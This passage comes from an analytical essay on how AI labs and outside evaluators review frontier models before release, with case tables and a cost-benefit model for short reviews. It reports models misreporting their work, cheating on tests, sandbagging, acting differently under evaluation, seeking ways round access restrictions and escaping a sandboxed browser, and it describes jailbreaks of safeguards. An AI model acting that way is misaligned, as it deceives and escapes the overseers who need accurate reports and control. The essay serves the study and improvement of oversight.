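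The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Disappearing messages could have hidden a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. The researchers are prominent critics, so their suspicion is understandable, but that doesn't prove anything about OpenAI's motive. OpenAI could have a sound case that it can't publish without revealing the secret it wants to protect, but it could still have given the three researchers a written explanation in private.

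They also feared that OpenAI would use the affair as an excuse to cut off METR, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports. OpenAI said it remained committed to outside evaluators and agreed with the letter's recommendations. It did not cut off METR, and signed its new agreement with them the following month. But the approved lists of employees are consistent with a milder version of that fear, in which OpenAI keeps contact with METR but controls it more closely.

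The dismissals could make outside review less effective even if OpenAI was entirely justified. Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. An employee with a doubt about a launch now has to guess which remarks to an evaluator are safe, and when a decision is due in hours, the easiest choice is to say nothing. Anthropic's rule is easier to follow, since staff may share anything except a few named categories. It would still forbid telling METR about a model's architecture, so it might not have protected the three researchers, but they would have known what they couldn't share.

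### What outside rules require

Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord, which commits them to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The commitment is voluntary, and NPR reports that without uniform rules, evaluators face an imbalance of power and possible conflicts of interest. A company could apparently satisfy the quoted wording with a single evaluator of its own choice.

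The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched for a suitable evaluator and failed to find one, in which case they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk. The developer still judges the risk in every case. The AI Act also allows the European Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, with fines for refusal, but evaluators don't have this power.

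So neither the accord nor the code gives an outside evaluator the authority to stop a release. In the United States, even the government's power to intervene is in dispute. Nathan Calvin thinks a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a company's systems, and would override parts of state law. Mowshowitz reports this criticism in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* and praises Amodei for answering Calvin at length. Amodei cites costly steps Anthropic has taken for safety, including supporting California's law SB 53 and delaying Mythos.

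A common scale would make the different arrangements easier to compare. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes one with four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, auditors examine a system for a limited time. At the highest, they continuously verify the company's claims, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. The pilot at OpenAI and Apollo's four-month assessment look closer to the bottom of this scale. METR's arrangement at Anthropic is higher because METR has broader access and can follow events as they happen. It is still far from the top because METR has to trust that Anthropic's systems show it everything they should. A higher level gives more assurance that a company's claims are true, but an auditor at any level might have no power to act on what it finds.

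Evaluators without the authority to stop a launch can put pressure on a company by publishing, but this is slow. If a developer decides on Friday to launch on Monday, an evaluator's objection may still be going through redaction when the first customers start using the model. An agreement could solve this by letting the evaluator announce, without review, the single fact that it objected to the launch.

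A stronger option is to let an embedded evaluator, like an uneasy tester, delay a launch for two days, during which the board must hear and answer the objection. The main argument against this is that it would change the evaluator's role. An organisation that can delay a product shares responsibility for the decision and may become reluctant to criticise a launch it allowed earlier. It would also face much more commercial pressure than an adviser, and companies would have a stronger motive to choose lenient evaluators. A short delay limits these problems better than a permanent veto because the board still makes the final decision. Urgent security fixes would again need an exception.

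## Short reviews compared with full pre-deployment assessment

Reviewers in the cases so far had from a few hours to three months, and their access and independence varied just as widely.

| Case | Time | Access | Independence | Stop authority | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger teleconference, 1986 | Under nine hours | Flight and test data, none as cold as the forecast | Contractor's staff | The company's effective veto, which its managers gave up | Cold raised the risk | Contradictions in their own charts |
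| Abbottabad red team, 2011 | Unknown; ended days before the raid | The CIA's existing intelligence | Outside the CIA, same government | None | Reasons to doubt the CIA's confidence | Its main objection was wrong |
| GPT-4o launch, 2024 | About a week | The model | Employees | None | Nothing alarming | No catastrophic danger known |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Not given | Conversations with the model | Employees | None | The model felt wrong | A measurement of the fault |
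| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | 24 hours | The model, its internals and training records | Employees | None, but a block stayed in place | Misreported work, better hiding of side tasks | Reckless acts in long tasks |
| DeepMind's safety case | Three months, part-time | Public documents | Outsiders | None; model already in use | Gaps in both premises | Anything that required testing the model |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports | Three to ten weeks | Private documents and staff answers | Outsiders; Anthropic could veto two reviews | None; models already in use | A wrong answer about training, a weak survey | Unknown |
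| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | 27 days from first warning to release | Full for staff, partial for outsiders | Employees and outside testers | Company leaders | Critical hacking ability | OpenAI's own tests missed the out-of-scope attacks that UK AISI found |
| OpenAI's monitoring, 2026 | Three weeks | Code, documents, some staff | Outsiders | None | Several weaknesses | Whether the fixes worked |

### Patterns and exceptions

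Even the shortest reviews found real problems. Thiokol's engineers correctly identified the danger within hours, and Anthropic's team noticed within a day that Mythos Preview misrepresented its work. Short reviews were worst at finding faults that appear only in long or varied use.

Access determined which kinds of faults reviewers could find. The team that had only DeepMind's documents found gaps in the reasoning over three months, but learned nothing new about how Gemini behaves. Anthropic's team learned a lot about Mythos Preview's behaviour in a day.

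More time or data didn't always help. NASA's weeks of readiness reviews and OpenAI's user trial of the 2025 update both produced falsely reassuring results.

A very short test can also be decisive. In April 2026 UK AISI attacked the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, reports that it took six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for many forbidden requests. That one success was enough to refute the claim that the safeguards held. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and confirmed the fix in its own red-teaming campaigns, but UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration. Confirming that no such jailbreak remains would take much longer than finding the first.

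Hardly any of these reviewers could stop anything, so the outcome often depended on what would happen if nobody acted. The Challenger launch and the GPT-4o update went ahead by default, and Mythos Preview stayed blocked by default.

Nine cases can't isolate the effect of review time, because the dangers, people and access also differed. The public hears about a rushed review mainly when it goes wrong or when a company chooses to describe it, so successful reviews that companies didn't describe are probably missing from the table.

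### What a full assessment contains

The summary of Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 gives a typical list of subjects: chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, high-stakes misalignment and cyberattacks. Developers combine five kinds of work to cover these subjects.

The first is capability elicitation, the attempt to get a model's best performance on a dangerous task. A low score may only mean that the testers prompted the model poorly, so they give it tools, let it retry and use a "helpful-only" version trained to answer every request. They also check whether the model is deliberately underperforming. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using an AI system to read GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR judge that the model probably wasn't doing this. The same check caught many cases of cheating.

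Cheating can make a capability score almost meaningless. METR (2026) tried to measure how long software tasks could be, in human working time, before GPT-5.6 Sol completed only half of them, but the model often exploited faults in the tests. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and 71 hours if it left them out (95 per cent confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours). METR considered none of these figures robust, and another month of running the same tasks would not have settled how to count the cheating. METR relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol would not fully automate AI research.

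In a human uplift trial, novices attempt part of a dangerous process, some with the model's help and some with only ordinary sources such as the internet. The difference in success rates between the groups estimates how much the model would help a real attacker. These trials need many people. For example, if 20 per cent of novices succeed without the model and 40 per cent with it, the organisers need about 80 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

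Expert probing is a faster substitute. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how biologists tried their own scenarios on helpful-only versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, then scored how much the model would help both an expert like themselves and a novice. However, an expert with twenty years of experience may misjudge what would stop a novice.

Safeguard attacks test whether outsiders can get past a model's protections. UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI looked for weaknesses, OpenAI strengthened the system, and UK AISI attacked again. This produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025).

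The same post describes an attack that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have missed if it had stopped after its first analysis. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought attackers couldn't use them. After further analysis, it combined them with another kind of attack and succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, but the product had already been released when CAISI tested it.

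Alignment tests put the model in situations where it could misbehave. Anthropic's automated audit runs 2,300 sessions per model, based on about 1,150 scenarios, and scores the model's conduct on several dozen measures. OpenAI tested how GPT-6 Astra reacts when a warning or access restriction blocks its work. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round the restriction 64 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for Astra.

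Outside testers can do any of this work. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, distinguishes between outsiders who check the developer's method, those who apply a different method, and those hired for expertise the developer lacks. Checking the method can expose a badly designed test, but a reviewer who only reads the design won't notice if someone ran the test incorrectly.

Even a full assessment can contain mistakes. OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores on 22 September, 19 days after publishing them, because it had misconfigured the tests.

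### How long the parts take

Outside testers often have little time even for a full pre-deployment assessment. The European Union's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week. For Sonnet 4.5, Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than that.

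| Work | Published time | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation under the EU code | At least 20 business days | Charnock and colleagues |
| Outside tests of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | About a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| Apollo Research's tests of GPT-6 Astra | Three days | OpenAI |
| UK AISI's successful attack on GPT-5.5's safeguards | Six hours | Transformer |
| UK AISI's repeated attacks on biological safeguards | May to August 2025 | OpenAI |
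| OpenAI's three campaigns to test biological safeguards | Over 5,000 hours | OpenAI |
| Outside review of OpenAI's method for testing its gpt-oss models | Several weeks | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's alignment assessment of Mythos Preview | Many hundreds of expert hours | Anthropic |

In principle, 125 people could do 5,000 hours of attacks in one working week. But they could not shorten the cycle in which an attacker finds a weakness, the developer repairs it and the attacker tries again, because each step depends on the result of the previous one.

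Charnock and colleagues think testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. They can use existing tests but usually can't design new ones or repeat tests that failed. But if testers have 20 business days, the developer may change the model so much in that time that the version they test no longer resembles the one it releases.

Deeper access to a model can make up for some of the missing time. For example, a tester who can see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word needs fewer repeated runs to estimate how often it gives a dangerous answer. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, credited greater access, along with better methods, for a more meaningful evaluation of GPT-5. Extra documents are less useful in a short review because reviewers have little time to read them. A developer should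 send documents weeks ahead and save the deeper model access for the review.

### What to prepare early

Most of the method can be prepared before the final snapshot exists. The Frontier Model Forum says that reviews of test design are most valuable early, when the developer can still change the tests. Contracts, computer access, thresholds and a checklist of assumptions like the one METR used for GPT-5 can also be ready in advance. A company can run an uplift trial on the previous model and keep the result as a baseline.

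Some assessments can cover a model that doesn't exist yet. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated the highest capabilities the company might reach in the next six months and asked whether those would be enough to cause the dangers it was studying. If a new model arrives within that period, reviewers can start by checking whether it exceeds the estimate. Anthropic used a related shortcut for Opus 4.8, which it judged no more capable than Mythos Preview, a model it had already assessed. Both shortcuts fail when a model's capabilities jump unexpectedly, as Astra's did in hacking, and such a jump is also the most likely reason for an urgent review.

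The model may learn from tests that are prepared early. To avoid this in its hacking tests, OpenAI built a private benchmark from 20 recently disclosed flaws. It also built its test of warnings after Astra's training had finished. Reviewers should withhold some tests from the developer until the final snapshot is ready.

Other work takes a fixed amount of time. Astra needed 29 hours to break out of a hardened browser, so a 24-hour review would have recorded that it failed to escape. Reviewing a safety argument also takes several exchanges with the developer, and the Frontier Model Forum advises allowing enough time for them. Collecting three weeks' worth of evidence from monitored use in two days would require giving more people access, which increases the exposure the review is meant to limit.

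### When a longer assessment is worth the delay

Suppose that 5 per cent of new models have a severe flaw. A short review catches 40 per cent of the flaws and a full assessment catches 80 per cent. Each wrongly flags 10 per cent of sound models, and the company holds every model that gets a flag. All these numbers are assumptions. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are flawed and 950 are sound:

| | Short review | Full assessment |
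|---|---|---|
| Flawed models flagged | 20 | 40 |
| Flawed models released | 30 | 10 |
| Sound models flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Sound models released | 855 | 855 |
| Chance of releasing a flawed model | 3% | 1% |
| Chance of a flaw after a clear result | 30/885 = 3.4% | 10/865 = 1.2% |
| Chance of a flaw after a flag | 20/115 = 17% | 40/135 = 30% |

The full assessment reduces the chance of releasing a flawed model by two percentage points. If a release with a severe flaw causes harm *H*, and the extra weeks of testing cost *D*, the full assessment is worth doing when 0.02 × *H* is greater than *D*, which means *H* must be more than 50 times *D*. If the delay costs $20 million, the threshold is $1 billion, which the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case used in their definition of severe harm. *D* should also include any harm to people who needed the model, such as defenders looking for security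 flaws.

The short review does better in this example than its 40 per cent detection rate suggests. It lowers the chance of releasing a flawed model from 5 per cent to 3, and the full assessment lowers it by only another two points but costs much more. However, five out of six flags from the short review are false alarms. A flag should therefore usually lead to more testing, because a company that abandoned every flagged model would lose many good ones.

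In general, if *p* is the chance of a flaw, *s* the share of flaws that the short review catches and *f* the share that the full assessment catches, the harm must exceed the cost of delay by a factor of 1 / (*p* × (*f* − *s*)). The answer is sensitive to all three inputs:

| Chance of a flaw | Short review catches | Full assessment catches | Harm must exceed cost of delay by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 80% | 50 times |
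| 1% | 40% | 80% | 250 times |
| 20% | 40% | 80% | 12.5 times |
| 5% | 10% | 80% | 29 times |
| 5% | 40% | 50% | 200 times |
| 5% | 40% | 40% | No amount of harm is enough |

The last row resembles the case of Mythos Preview, where neither the short nor the long tests detected the model's recklessness in long tasks. Waiting for more of the same tests would not have helped detect it.

Nobody knows these inputs for a real model, and using averages can mislead. Suppose that half of new models are familiar and half are a new kind. Familiar models have a 1 per cent chance of a flaw, and a full assessment catches 80 per cent of their flaws. The new kind have a 9 per cent chance, but the tests suit them badly and catch only 50 per cent. The short review catches 40 per cent in both groups. Using the averages, 5 per cent and 65 per cent, the full assessment seems worthwhile if a missed flaw would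 do more than 80 times as much harm as the delay. Calculating the benefit for each group and then averaging raises that threshold to about 154 times, because most flaws are in the new kind of model, where the full assessment catches a smaller share.

A more thorough assessment might also raise more false alarms. If the full assessment wrongly flagged 20 per cent of sound models, the company would hold another 95 sound models in every 1,000. If each of those holds cost twice as much as the original delay, the factor would rise from 50 to about 60.

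### Shared blind spots

A company might run two short reviews at once to catch more flaws. If each catches 40 per cent of flaws and misses them independently of the other, the chance that both miss a flaw is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so together they catch 64 per cent. Three such reviews would catch 78 per cent, almost as many as the full assessment. If all the reviewers miss the same flaws, two or three reviews still catch only 40 per cent.

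Most pairs of reviews fall between these extremes. Two reviews whose results have a correlation of 0.5 catch 52 per cent. Adding a second reviewer also increases false alarms. If a flag from either of two independent reviewers is enough to hold a model, they wrongly flag 19 per cent of sound models.

The main danger is that the decision-maker mistakes repetition for confirmation. In the earlier example, two clear results from independent reviewers lower the chance of a flaw from 5 per cent to 2.3 per cent. If the second reviewer only repeats the first one's results, the chance stays at 3.4 per cent, the same as after the first review.

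Reviewers from different organisations can miss the same problem. METR relied partly on OpenAI's benchmark scores to judge Sol, so an error in those scores could mislead both organisations. Evaluation awareness could also mislead everyone who tests the same model. If the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, ten outside organisations may all report the same reassuring result.

Both short reviews and full assessments could also miss sandbagging, which OpenAI doubts it could detect in Astra. Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, a monitoring researcher at OpenAI, who was "very worried" that Astra was already sandbagging on safety-related tasks. This is one employee's suspicion, which OpenAI has not publicly confirmed. If he is right, every assessment that depends on the model's effort could be wrong in the same direction.

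METR was somewhat reassured that Sol cheated fairly openly, because a company that catches this probably has a good chance of catching worse behaviour. If a later model showed far less misconduct, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says that ordinary pre-deployment testing cannot show whether a model has improved or is hiding its misconduct, and that outsiders would need deep access to the company's internal systems to tell the difference.

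Changing the method reduces overlap between reviews more reliably than adding people. OpenAI's honeypot test and UK AISI's simulation ranked Astra and Sol in opposite orders, and the disagreement was informative because the two organisations had built different situations. For a short review, one team could attack the written argument, another could test the model and a third could examine records of real use. A company can estimate the remaining overlap by planting known faults in test models and recording which teams find each one. If all three teams find the same four faults out of ten, together they have found no more than one team would have found alone.

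### A 48-hour review, hour by hour

The cases and experiments suggest how to arrange a short review, although nobody has tested this whole sequence. Before the review starts, the company needs working tests, thresholds, a safety case that includes a list of doubts about it, and an agreement that lets outside evaluators see the evidence. It also needs to name the person who will decide, preferably someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch.

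The schedule runs from noon to noon two days later, which leaves two nights for automated tests. In the last column, "experiments" means researchers have compared a similar step with an alternative, though rarely for decisions like this one. "Cases" means earlier events suggest the step would help. "Judgement" means there is no direct evidence.

| Hours | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | The decider fixes the snapshot and its proposed use, and confirms that the model stays on hold unless they approve it | Cases |
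| 1–2 | Testers start the model tests, longest first | Cases |
| 1–4 | Reviewers read the safety case alone and write down their doubts and private estimates | Experiments on unshared information, indirectly |
| 4–5 | Everyone does a premortem | Experiments |
| 5–8 | Assigned attackers each take one claim and send questions to the release team | Experiments |
| 8–20 | Automated tests run overnight | Judgement |
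| 20–24 | The release team answers, and the attackers give the decider a first report | One small field study, for the timing |
| 24–30 | Testers repeat broken or borderline tests, and an outside evaluator examines the most important claim | Judgement |
| 30–32 | Reviewers revise their estimates privately and write any dissent | Judgement |
| 32–44 | The longest tests finish overnight | Cases |
| 44–47 | The release team answers each dissent in writing, and the decider asks every reviewer by name whether they object | Cases |
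| 47–48 | The decider holds the model or approves a limited deployment with monitoring and an expiry date | Cases for the first two conditions; judgement for the expiry date |

Reviewers estimate the probability of each danger separately and say how much another week of testing could change each estimate. The person making the decision should see all the estimates, because an average would hide one reviewer's estimate of 30 per cent when everyone else's is 2 per cent.

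The company should assign people to attack a claim only when nobody sincerely doubts it. The Frontier Model Forum's list of common faults in safety reasoning is a useful starting point for these reviewers. They can ask whether the release team has treated a lack of evidence as evidence of safety, chosen only favourable data, argued in a circle or assumed that attackers won't try simple methods.

Model tests need thresholds with enough margin to allow for uncertainty, as *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) recommends. If company policy is to hold a model that solves five of ten hacking tasks, a 48-hour review might hold one that solves three, and count any test that crashed as solved until someone repeats it. The size of the margin is a matter of judgement, and a wider one will produce more false alarms.

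In each written dissent, the reviewer should state what they fear, what evidence supports it and what result would remove the objection. The dissent goes to the decider unedited, on the first page. The decider may overrule it but must write down why, so that the company can later compare the reason with what happened.

A clear result should normally lead to limited deployment. Suppose a flawed model does a tenth as much harm while only a small group can use it, and the full assessment continues in the meantime and catches everything the short review would. With the earlier numbers, the expected harm is 0.03 × 0.1 × *H* during the limited period and 0.01 × *H* afterwards, or 0.013 × *H* in total. The expected harm would be 0.03 × *H* with full release after the short review and 0.01 × *H* with waiting for the full assessment. Limited deployment therefore keeps 85 per cent of the safety benefit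 of waiting, while letting some people use the model at once. This doesn't work for dangers that don't depend on the number of users. If a model could help steal its own weights, one careless session might be enough, so a serious unanswered doubt of that kind should lead to a hold.

Monitoring alerts have to reach someone who can stop the model at any hour without asking the launch team. Monitoring also supplies evidence that the tests could not. For example, 20 people starting 50 sessions a day each would produce 14,000 sessions in two weeks. If the monitors are reliable and no failures are observed, the detection formula used for Mythos Preview would put the likely upper limit on the failure rate at about 0.02 per cent per session.

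The permission should expire after those two weeks, returning the model to hold unless someone renews it. Otherwise, a busy company could make a temporary approval permanent by forgetting about it. Renewal should require new evidence, or it could become as routine as NASA's waivers for the shuttle's seals.

A company could first try the whole schedule on an older model whose faults it already knows, using reviewers who have never worked on that model. After several such trials with different models, it could replace the assumed 40 per cent with its own estimate of the share of flaws reviewers can catch in 48 hours.
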